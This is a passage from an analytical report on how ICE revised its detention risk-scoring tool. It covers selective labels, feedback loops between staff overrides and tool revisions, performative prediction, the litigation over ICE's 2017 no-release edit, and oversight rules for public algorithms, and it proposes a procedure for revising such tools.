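Y* is 1 if the person would fail when released, D is 1 if staff release the person, and Y is 1 if the file records a failure. For a detained person, Y is 0 whatever Y* is. An analyst who forgets this will count every detained person as a success. The table shows how much the analyst's handling of detained people matters when the true failure rate is 10 per cent throughout.

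| What the analyst does | Old version, 600 released | New version, 50 released |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the people released | 10% (standard error 1.2 points) | 10% (standard error 4.2 points) |
| Counts detained people as successes | 6% | 0.5% |
| Counts detained people as failures | 46% | 95.5% |
| Predicts detention instead of failure | 40% | 95% |

Without assumptions about who was detained, the group's failure rate under the old version could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if every detained person is counted as a success, to 46 per cent, if every one is counted as a failure. Under the new version, the range is 0.5 to 95.5 per cent.

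The missing outcomes also limit which new versions an agency can test on its old records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, shows that the uncertainty in comparing staff with a tool acting alone is proportional to the share of people whom staff reject and the tool would accept. A detention agency can therefore measure what a harsher version would have done, but can only guess at the effects of a more lenient one.

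Maryland's 2025 tool and Nebraska's draft points are both limited because researchers derived them from data on young people who were not detained, and the recommendations of each state's existing tool had influenced who was detained.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model fitted to such records estimates the risk among people whom staff were willing to release, not among everyone assessed. If officers release a child charged with a serious felony only when a reliable aunt has offered to supervise, the records will understate the risk among children charged with serious felonies. The error can therefore make a tool too lenient as well as too harsh.

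### Decisions in place of outcomes

An agency with few recorded outcomes may be tempted to predict staff decisions instead, because it has one for every case. In the example, a model trained on the old decisions would give low-scored people a 40 per cent chance of detention, and one trained on the new decisions would give them 95 per cent. If the tool recommends detention above 50 per cent, its recommendation for these people would change from release to detention, although they are no more dangerous than before. The model would also do well when tested against later decisions, because staff would mostly be following its recommendations.

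ICE edited its tool by hand and is not known to have retrained it. Retraining means fitting a model again to newer data. The feedback loop depended on administrators, who could have ignored a pattern in supervisors' decisions if they thought it unjustified, whereas an automatic procedure would not ignore a pattern for that reason.

Some tools predict outcomes that depend partly on officials' decisions. Allegheny County's hotline tool, for example, predicts whether a child will later enter care, which depends on both what happens to the child and what caseworkers and courts decide. If a high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation makes removal more likely, the score can help cause the removals used to train a later version.

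*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at the company Altitude that advised clinicians treating chronic illness. When the company tried to improve the recommendations using clinicians' feedback, some sound recommendations gradually disappeared because clinicians who lacked the skill to carry them out kept overriding them. The paper does not report how many disappeared or what happened to the patients.

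It illustrates the problem with a class of heart failure drugs that reduces the risk of hospital admission by about 26 per cent. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care doctors reject the recommendation to start the drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A model that treats each rejection as a vote against the drug will stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*, and propose sorting overrides by cause before learning from them:

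| Cause of the override | What to change |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not | The information the system records |
| The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The model that ranks treatments |
| There is no time or staff to act on the advice | Nothing; leave the case out of training |
| A local protocol requires something else | The system's record of local rules |
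| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support offered |

If ICE had used this scheme in 2013, it would have treated overrides in expedited removal cases as conflicts with a rule, as it in fact did when correcting them. It would also have treated many of the drink-driving overrides this way, recording the field offices' policies without changing its estimate of how dangerous a drunk driver is.

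For real disagreements, Singh and colleagues give more weight to skilled clinicians. Their model can be written as

chance of preferring the alternative = σ(β × (value of the alternative − value of the recommendation))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β rises with the clinician's skill. Suppose the recommendation is better by 2 units. A clinician with a β of 2 would prefer the alternative only 2 per cent of the time, while one with a β of 0.5 would do so 27 per cent of the time. A rejection by the first clinician is therefore much stronger evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

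The weakness is that the system has to infer both a clinician's skill and the cause of an override, because neither appears directly in the data. An agency that measured skill by agreement with the tool could dismiss every objection as incompetence. Medicine and probation also have an advantage over detention, because staff can see what happens whether or not they followed the advice. Singh and colleagues have yet to report tests of their method's predictions.

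### Scores that change their meaning

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people as low risk, with scores of 0 to 4, and another 1,000 as medium risk. In the low group, 100 people fail (10 per cent), and in the medium group 250 do (25 per cent). Administrators then lower the top score for low risk from 4 to 3, as ICE did in January 2014. The change moves the 200 people who scored 4 into the medium group, and 36 of them fail.

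The low group now has 64 failures among 800 people, or 8 per cent, and the medium group has 286 among 1,200, or 23.8 per cent. The failure rate has fallen in both groups, although the same 350 people fail. Anyone comparing the groups from one year to the next could wrongly conclude that the revision made everybody safer. Pooling the two years would also mislead, because it would mix two definitions of "medium risk".

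The date of an assessment does not always show which rules were used. Evans and Koulish found that ICE introduced separate versions of its tool on 11, 12 and 13 January 2014, so a record marked only "January 2014, medium risk" could come from any of four versions. ICE's documents also conflict. Under a staff guide from March 2013, people with two voluntary returns (departures without a removal order) received the higher flight points, but the agency's spreadsheet of scoring changes still required three.

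The solution is to rescore every case under a single version of the tool, which requires the original answers as well as the final ratings. ICE gave Evans and Koulish summary results for 1.4 million assessments but factor-by-factor details for only 2,500, so outsiders can rescore only a small fraction. ICE presumably has the rest of the details. But if officers stop recording an answer once it no longer earns points, later cases cannot be scored under the old rules.

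### Disagreement that leaves no record

Under the old version in the example, staff detained 400 people against a recommendation to release them, so the file contains 400 overrides and, if staff followed the procedure, 400 explanations. If administrators had instead referred all 1,000 cases to supervisors without a recommendation, and the supervisors had made the same decisions, the file would contain no overrides and no explanations. It would still include the 400 detentions, but nobody could tell in which cases a supervisor had thought the tool was wrong.

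Once the tool recommends detention, staff have to explain releases instead of detentions, so they give reasons for the 50 releases and none for the 950 detentions. An administrator who reads the file will find that staff rarely disagree with the tool, and always in favour of leniency, even though they detain far more people than before.

Evans and Koulish report that after ICE's 2014 revision, many people who would once have been rated low risk were referred to a supervisor without a recommendation. The screen linked to further facts that supervisors were supposed to weigh, such as a person's age on entering the country, but the tool did not require supervisors to record when or why they used their discretion.

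An agency can attach a requirement to a referral. From February 2015, for example, an ICE supervisor needed the field office director's approval to detain someone solely for abusing a visa. An agency could similarly ask supervisors for a reason whenever they decide a referred case. Recording these decisions could also help researchers, who cannot study unrecorded overrides. Dyevre found little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions.

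### When the loop settles and when it drifts

In a simple model, administrators keep moving a tool's cut-off to match staff practice. The tool recommends detention for scores of 10 or more, but staff detain people who score 7 or more, so administrators lower the cut-off to 7. What happens next depends on why staff had chosen 7.

Perhaps staff prefer a cut-off of 4 and had compromised halfway between that and the tool's cut-off. If so, with the tool now at 7, they detain from 5.5. Or perhaps they always want to be 3 points stricter than the tool, as a safety margin, in which case they now detain from 4.

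| | Fixed preference: tool | Fixed preference: staff | Fixed margin: tool | Fixed margin: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Version 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Version 3 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4 | 1 |
| In the long run | 4 | 4 | Detains everyone | Detain everyone |

If staff choose a cut-off of a + b × (the tool's cut-off), and each new version adopts the staff's choice, the cut-off settles at a ÷ (1 − b) when b is between −1 and 1. For staff with a fixed preference, a is 2 and b is 0.5, so it settles at 4. For staff who want a fixed margin, a is −3 and b is 1, so the cut-off drops by 3 points with each version until nobody is detained.

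Even when the process settles, the final threshold is harsher than the practice administrators set out to match. Staff started detaining at a score of 7, rather than lower, only because the old tool restrained them. The two kinds of staff also look identical under version 1, because both are 3 points away from the tool. Administrators can tell them apart only after the first revision, when the gap shrinks to 1.5 points for one kind and stays at 3 for the other.

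ICE's history cannot show which pattern its supervisors followed. In the model, staff respond only to the tool, but *The Human Factor* found that dissent at ICE changed even when the rules stayed the same.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same kind of loop for statistical models. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its use produces would give the same model.

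Their simplest example is a biased coin, which can be recast as two equal groups of people on probation. Without a tool, 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would miss an appointment. Officers give more appointments to people with high predictions, which makes those people more likely to miss one. Suppose the true rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50 per cent, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points it is below.

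The first model predicts that 70 per cent of the riskier group will miss an appointment. Officers act on this prediction, and 74 per cent miss one. A model retrained on those results predicts 74 per cent, which raises the true rate to 74.8 per cent, and with further retraining both figures settle at 75 per cent. The tool itself has caused 5 percentage points of that risk, but an ordinary validation would find nothing wrong because the prediction now matches the true rate.

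Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a *performatively optimal* one, which has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces. In this example, the optimal model predicts 83 per cent for the riskier group, and 77 per cent of that group miss an appointment. Its average squared error is lower than the stable model's because using it makes the two groups' behaviour differ more, which makes that behaviour easier to predict. An agency that wants fewer missed appointments should therefore not judge its tool by prediction error alone.

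Retraining is guaranteed to settle only under fairly strict conditions. The measure of error must be smooth and *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. The data must also respond only moderately to changes in the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition as

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the bowl, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If any of the conditions fails, the guarantee is lost, though retraining may still settle.

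Points-based tools fit these conditions poorly. Moving a cut-off by one point, or changing one box of a matrix, can change the recommendation for everyone affected at once. The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times would produce the same kind of data. Dissent swung within single versions of the ICE tool, which suggests that this assumption would often be false.

A model can be stable and still be wrong. In the running example, a model trained on decisions predicts that staff will detain 95 per cent of low-scored people. If staff keep following its recommendation, the next round of data will again have a detention rate of 95 per cent for this group, even though 90 per cent of the people the model recommends detaining would have caused no trouble.

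### Runaway feedback in policing

Some feedback loops become more extreme with each round. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day, a ball is drawn at random, the only officer goes to the area of that colour, and the ball is returned to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added.

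When the areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the balls the model starts with and on early luck, and nobody can learn from the records that the areas are equal. When the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually spends all his time in the area with 11 per cent, even under the generous assumption that he finds crime at its true rate wherever he goes.

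The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Dividing patrols according to those estimates would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to the busier of two areas, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem because the reports come from both areas wherever the officer is. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula sends about 60 per cent of patrols to the busier area.

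Ensign and colleagues propose discarding crime records in proportion to the attention each area receives. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one of two areas, the agency drops 90 per cent of the crimes that officers discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. This restored roughly the right split of patrols in their simulations, including those of PredPol, a commercial policing product. However, the method wastes a great deal of data and may fail if discoveries and reports do not reflect true crime rates, which the researchers acknowledge is often the case.

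Sending more police to an area produces more records of crime there, but detaining more people of a certain kind produces fewer records of what they do when free. A detention tool fitted to outcomes is therefore more likely to keep its errors than to amplify them, because the agency no longer gets the evidence that could correct them. A child welfare hotline is closer to policing, since investigators find neglect only in the families they visit.

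### Remedies and their costs

Fitting a tool to outcomes instead of staff decisions stops it from simply copying staff. Someone then has to follow each released person, perhaps for years in an immigration case, and the outcome must not be another decision by the same staff. Outcomes for people in detention are still missing.

Labelling records by version takes little work. Each record should contain the version number, the original answers, the recommendation, the decision and the reason for it, including in referred cases. Old records are also worth keeping for retraining. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can reach a stable model in a wider range of problems than using the latest round alone, and in their tests it did so faster. The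 main drawback is the staff time required, which matters for a form as long as ICE's.

Reviewing a random sample of cases can recover disagreement that the data no longer records. For example, a second supervisor could read the file in one of every 20 cases, without seeing the tool's recommendation, and write down their own decision. For 1,000 cases, that means 50 extra reviews, none of which would affect anyone's detention or release. The reviews would show where staff and the tool differ, but not which was right.

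To measure the failure rate among people detained under the new version, the agency would have to release some people whom staff would have detained. If it randomly released 100 of the 950 detainees, about 10 would fail, giving an estimated failure rate of about 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The other 90 would avoid unnecessary detention. The agency could do this only where the law allows release, and its leaders would have to defend the policy if someone released at random committed a crime.

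A less drastic option is to assign cases at random to the old and new versions, leave the decision to staff, and compare the results, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in Dane County. Suppose staff using the old version release 600 of 1,000 people and 60 fail, while staff using the new version release 50 of 1,000 similar people and 5 fail. With the new version, staff prevent 55 failures by detaining 550 more people, 495 of them needlessly. The new version is better only if one failure is at least nine times as bad as one needless detention. A drawback of this option is that people with identical records receive different recommendations during the trial.

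An agency that has only its existing records can try a statistical correction. The usual method gives more weight to released people who resemble those in detention. Suppose half of the 1,000 people have a stable address. Staff release 400 of these 500, and 20 of them fail. Staff also release 200 of the 500 people without a stable address, and 30 of them fail. The failure rate among everyone released is 8.3 per cent. But each released person with an address represents 1.25 people (500/400), and each released person without one represents 2.5 (500/200). The weighted failures are 25 + 75 = 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent.

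This works only if the agency has recorded everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of person has some chance of release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results under those assumptions and only a range of possible results without them. The first assumption is doubtful wherever supervisors act on details that the form omits. The second fails if a revision is so harsh that some kinds of people are never released. Even if staff release one person without an address, that person's behaviour has to represent that of 500 people.

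Differences between decision-makers can help when important facts are missing from the records. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called *contraction*, which starts with the most lenient decision-maker. Suppose she releases 90 of 100 people. To test the tool at a release rate of 70 per cent, an analyst removes the 20 of her 90 with the highest scores and counts the failures among the other 70. The analyst can then compare that count with the one for a stricter decision-maker who released 70 of 100 similar people. Contraction cannot test a release rate higher than hers, so if she releases only 5 of 100 people, it gives no information about a tool that would release 60. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to train a model as well as to test one.

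*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating staff agreement as evidence when they almost never release a certain kind of person, and filling in the missing outcomes to match their judgment. This is reasonable if the staff are experts who reached the same view independently, but not if they are all following the same instruction. At ICE after June 2017, when nearly all low-risk people were detained, this method would have labeled those people dangerous.

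## Who may change a tool, and what checks apply

ICE headquarters could rewrite the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) without asking Congress, a court or the public. *The Human Factor* counts 19 versions used between 2012 and 2016, or roughly one every three months.

### Why an edit can avoid public notice

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency must normally publish a proposal and invite comments before making a rule that creates new law, rights or duties. It can skip these steps for internal procedures and for policy statements that leave officials free to decide each case. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) only makes recommendations, and a supervisor can reject them, so ICE could treat a change to the points the tool assigns as an internal matter.

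ICE's software edit in June 2017 cut releases by about half, Hausman found, but officers kept the formal power to release people, so lawyers had no written rule to challenge. A rule forbidding all releases would have contradicted regulations that let officers release people who are not dangerous and are likely to attend their hearings, and lawyers could have challenged it the same week it was issued.

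Courts can disregard this distinction. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 opinion on ICE's detention practice in New York, the federal judge Alvin Hellerstein lists cases in which judges inferred a binding policy from an agency's conduct. In one, the Federal Communications Commission had applied a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only 8. In another, from 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency had used a mathematical model to decide whether waste was hazardous, with 4 exceptions in 100 cases. A low override rate can therefore count against an agency in court. ICE treated a low rate as a sign that the RCA was working, but it also suggests that staff treat the recommendation as binding.

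An agency has to give reasons for changing a policy even when it does not have to invite comments. Hellerstein notes that this duty also covers practices that a court infers from conduct. On 30 September 2026, another New York judge struck down an ICE policy that widely permitted arrests at immigration courthouses. Sundaram (2026), in *US judge in NY indefinitely blocks ICE from making arrests*, reports that the judge found no explanation of why giving officers "unfettered discretion" was better than the earlier restrictions. But people can demand reasons only for changes they know about, and new points in a database are much harder to notice than arrests in a courthouse.

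An agency has legitimate reasons to change a tool quickly and in private. In 2013 the RCA was offering bond to people whom the law required ICE to detain, and a public consultation would have delayed the correction for months. A new administration is also entitled to change enforcement priorities within the law. Confidentiality matters because people who know that six months at one address lowers their score may invent an address. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold information about some law enforcement methods if disclosure could help people evade the law.

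These reasons do not justify all of ICE's secrecy. ICE could put an urgent edit into effect and publish it the next day. Detainees can lie about an address, but they cannot alter a conviction in a police database. The Public Safety Assessment's points are public. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Evans and Koulish report that people whom the RCA wrongly classed as subject to mandatory detention received a notice saying they could not ask an immigration judge to review their detention. Neither the judges nor the detainees' lawyers saw the RCA's result. According to The Intercept, detainees received a basic form that gave ICE's decision but no risk levels, and they could not appeal within the agency.

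### How the ICE edits came to light

Koulish and a fellow academic, Mark Noferi, made the first records requests in 2011, asking for results from the pilot offices in Baltimore and Washington. ICE eventually sent them 505 printouts, which gave each person's result but not the method behind it. In autumn 2014 they and three colleagues sent five more requests, for the scoring rules, the training materials and the results. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had no records on the risk algorithm or the mandatory detention rules, although it had described the tool to Congress and was using it nationwide.

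Benjamin Casper, Evans and Koulish sued in Minnesota on 16 February 2016. The two sides signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office, so that a change of government lawyers could not delay or reopen it. The plaintiffs were still disputing ICE's compliance in April 2018. By then ICE had made the June 2017 edit, which the released rules do not cover.

The public learned of that edit in June 2018, a year after it took effect, when an ICE spokesman confirmed it to Reuters. The following month the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for the tool's questions, weights and recent changes. The request, which appears in NYCLU's *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2018), also sought the scores and recommendation for each person assessed in New York and Buffalo, and whether the officer and supervisor had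 agreed. The group said it no longer knew how to advise people who might be detained. NYCLU received almost no response for months and sued in December 2018. The suit produced the New York records that Hausman and others later analysed.

On 28 February 2020, NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, used those records to bring a class action, Velesaca v. Decker. They claimed that ICE's New York office had secretly adopted a "no-release policy" in mid-2017. They argued that the policy violated immigration law's requirement of an individual decision, the constitutional right to due process, and the duty to explain a change of policy. They also claimed disability discrimination.

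One of the two named plaintiffs, Abraham Uzategui, lived with his wife and daughters and had been charged with petty larceny. The other, Jose Velesaca, had two drink-driving convictions, and an immigration judge later refused to release him because of that history. The suit asked the court only to make ICE consider each case properly, not to release either man.

ICE denied that the policy existed. It argued that supervisors made the final decision and that they had been departing from the RCA more often. It added that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or a pending charge. Hellerstein replied that this figure could not explain a sudden change unless people arrested before 2017 had cleaner records, which ICE did not claim. He wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". On 31 March 2020 he ordered the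 New York office not to apply any practice stricter than those it used before 6 June 2017. He granted no relief on the disability claim because the plaintiffs had no data to support it.

In a preliminary ruling, the court found that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove the policy existed. It did not decide whether ICE should have consulted the public before editing the RCA. The case depended on how steeply releases had fallen, which was to about 2 per cent. An edit that lowered them from 20 to 15 per cent would have been much harder to challenge this way.

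About eight months later, an ICE official testified that the office had made no substantive change to comply with the order. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* reports that the office was still using the 2017 version of the tool.

The two sides settled in March 2022, almost five years after the edit. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) left the RCA as it was, and ICE kept the right to change it. ICE admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to consider each person individually, train its New York officers and have them complete a separate worksheet. It also had to tell the officers that the RCA could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, but that release and bond were always available for anyone the law allowed ICE to release.

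ICE also had to give the plaintiffs' lawyers quarterly data on scores, recommendations, final decisions, and whether officers and supervisors agreed with the tool. These are the data needed to calculate override rates, but a protective order restricts their use.

The lawyers went back to court in March 2025. In their motion they counted one release and no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). In August Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. He found that since March 2022 only 0.8 per cent of cases had ended in release and 0.4 per cent in a bond, Newsday reports. He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that he extended monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply. One of the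 lawyers, Anne Venhuizen, told City Limits that "what compliance looks like isn't clear".

By the autumn of 2025, the government was also reinterpreting immigration law to try to make fewer people eligible for bond. According to NYCLU, a federal appeals court rejected that interpretation in the case of a man who had lived in the United States for more than 20 years. Under that interpretation, ICE would have had no release decision to make about people like him, whatever the RCA recommended.

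### What current rules require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It classes many public scoring systems as high-risk, including some that assess people entering the EU. The staff who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and know about the tendency to rely on it too much. The provider, usually the developer, must monitor the system's performance after deployment. The system needs a new assessment of its compliance with the Act after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider had not planned in its first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For most public uses, providers do this assessment themselves.

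These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for this kind of system.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using a system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

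Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019, and the government amended it in June 2025. Federal departments must publish an impact assessment before using a system and update it when the system's functions or scope change. The assessment includes questions on whether the department will log overrides and record changes to the system. Departments must also publish information on how well the system meets its objectives.

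| | EU Act | US memorandum | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers points set by hand | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Duty when the tool changes | New assessment after a substantial modification | Continued monitoring | Updated public assessment if functions or scope change |
| Requires publication of override rates | No | No | No |
| Requires publication of every edit | No | No | No |

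The first row matters most for the RCA. The EU Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the US memorandum has a similar exclusion. The RCA is such a system, as far as ICE has disclosed its workings. A fitted model with little influence could therefore face more checks than a hand-made points table that affects hundreds of thousands of detention decisions. Canada's definition avoids this problem by including rule-based systems that assist an official, but a department there could still argue that moving a cut-off by one point changes neither the tool's functions nor its scope.

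### Whether human oversight is enough

All three sets of rules rely partly on a person who can reject the tool's output. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 such policies. It argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it anyway makes a bad tool look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. Green would make an agency show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool.

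ICE's defence in the New York case is a good example of the second fault. The agency cited its supervisors' power to decide as proof that it was treating people as individuals, but those supervisors were releasing almost nobody. The 2022 settlement relied on the same power, and releases stayed near zero.

Green demands evidence about the particular arrangement in which people oversee an algorithm. Studies provide this for the Allegheny County hotline and for the experiment with social workers in *Better Together?*, and oversight worked in both cases. That human oversight sometimes works is consistent with Green's position. ICE has no comparable evidence.

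Another option is to leave the decision to a person, but one who is more independent. In *Risk Assessment Tools*, Chugh (2022) proposes that immigration judges, rather than ICE officials, use a reformed tool whose factors clearly affect whether people return to court. This would remove the supervisor who answers to the agency making the arrest. But immigration judges also work for the executive branch, and detainees may wait weeks to see one.

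Outside oversight often depends on objections from staff, which is a further difficulty for Green's proposal. The overrides in expedited removal cases exposed a real conflict with the law, so an agency should keep the power to override, even if it is a poor safeguard on its own. Approval before adoption would not have been enough at ICE either, because the 2012 rules could recommend release and later edits removed that option. Major revisions would also need approval.

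### A procedure for revising a tool

An agency should start by recording the reasons for overrides in categories it can count, as Steinhart's guide recommends. ICE could have used four codes: the law requires detention, field office policy requires it, the file contains a fact the tool omits, or the tool gives a fact the wrong weight. The first two codes would have separated the expedited removal cases, and probably many drink-driving cases, from disagreements about risk.

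The next step is to check outcomes, as researchers did for federal probation by comparing risk levels with later arrests. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* points out that the RCA's accuracy is hard to judge or improve without follow-up data. ICE could have followed many people, since in the tool's first 17 months it released 19,586 outright and offered bond to another 30,436. If a tenth of those released outright had absconded, the standard error of that rate would have been only 0.2 percentage points. ICE could have tested whether people with a drink-driving charge did worse than others with the same score, though it would have needed a statistical correction for those it detained.

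The check should record who was in custody as well as what staff decided. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that in Dane County some defendants paid cash bail and went home, while others stayed in jail even though the judge had released them on a signature, because another authority wanted them held.

Before adopting new rules, the agency should run them on old cases, much as Pierce County, Washington, tried out its draft form on real arrests. A trial run in 2014 would have shown ICE how many people the new cut-offs moved up a level, including those affected only by the combination of two edits. One in 2015 would have shown how little family and community ties could now help recent entrants, and one in 2017 would have shown how many people were about to lose a release recommendation.

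Old cases cannot show how staff will respond, which is the purpose of a *staged or randomised introduction*. Dane County randomised by case, but an agency can also randomise by office. ICE had introduced the RCA itself in stages, starting with pilot offices, so it knew how to do this. With 24 offices, it could have split the June 2017 edit into four groups of six:

| | Old flight points | New flight points |
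|---|---|---|
| Tool can recommend release | 6 offices | 6 offices |
| Tool cannot recommend release | 6 offices | 6 offices |

Comparing the rows would have shown the effect of removing the release recommendation, and comparing the columns would have shown the effect of the new points. Hausman's study could not separate these two effects. With only 24 offices, the estimates would have been rough, and a lawful trial would still have required an individual decision for each person.

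The agency should then enter the revision in a *public change log*. New Jersey's courts came close to this in 2017, when they announced which weapons offences would lead to stricter recommendations. An entry for ICE's June 2017 edit, filled in from what is now public, would look like this:

| Entry | June 2017 edit |
|---|---|
| What changed | Recommendation of release removed; flight points altered; fewer referrals to supervisors |
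| Reason | The president's executive order on border security |
| Evidence that the change improves prediction | None published |
| Expected effect on releases | None published |
| Measured effect | Releases fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent of decisions |

It took a journalist, two lawsuits and an academic study to establish these details. If ICE had published the entry on the day of the edit, lawyers could have asked the agency for its reasons that summer instead of in 2020. An agency with good grounds to keep an item secret can still disclose in its log that the item changed and how many people the change is likely to affect.

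Finally, the agency needs a date for the next validation that does not depend on complaints. Hardyman and Austin recommend validating every three to five years for prisons, and Maryland requires validation by state law, which is harder to postpone than an agency's own plan. For the RCA, three years from the national launch would have been January 2016. A validation then could have tested whether the date of entry, which had dominated the flight score for almost a year, predicted absconding. Staff were by then overriding the tool much less often than in 2013, so without a fixed date ICE had little reason to run one.
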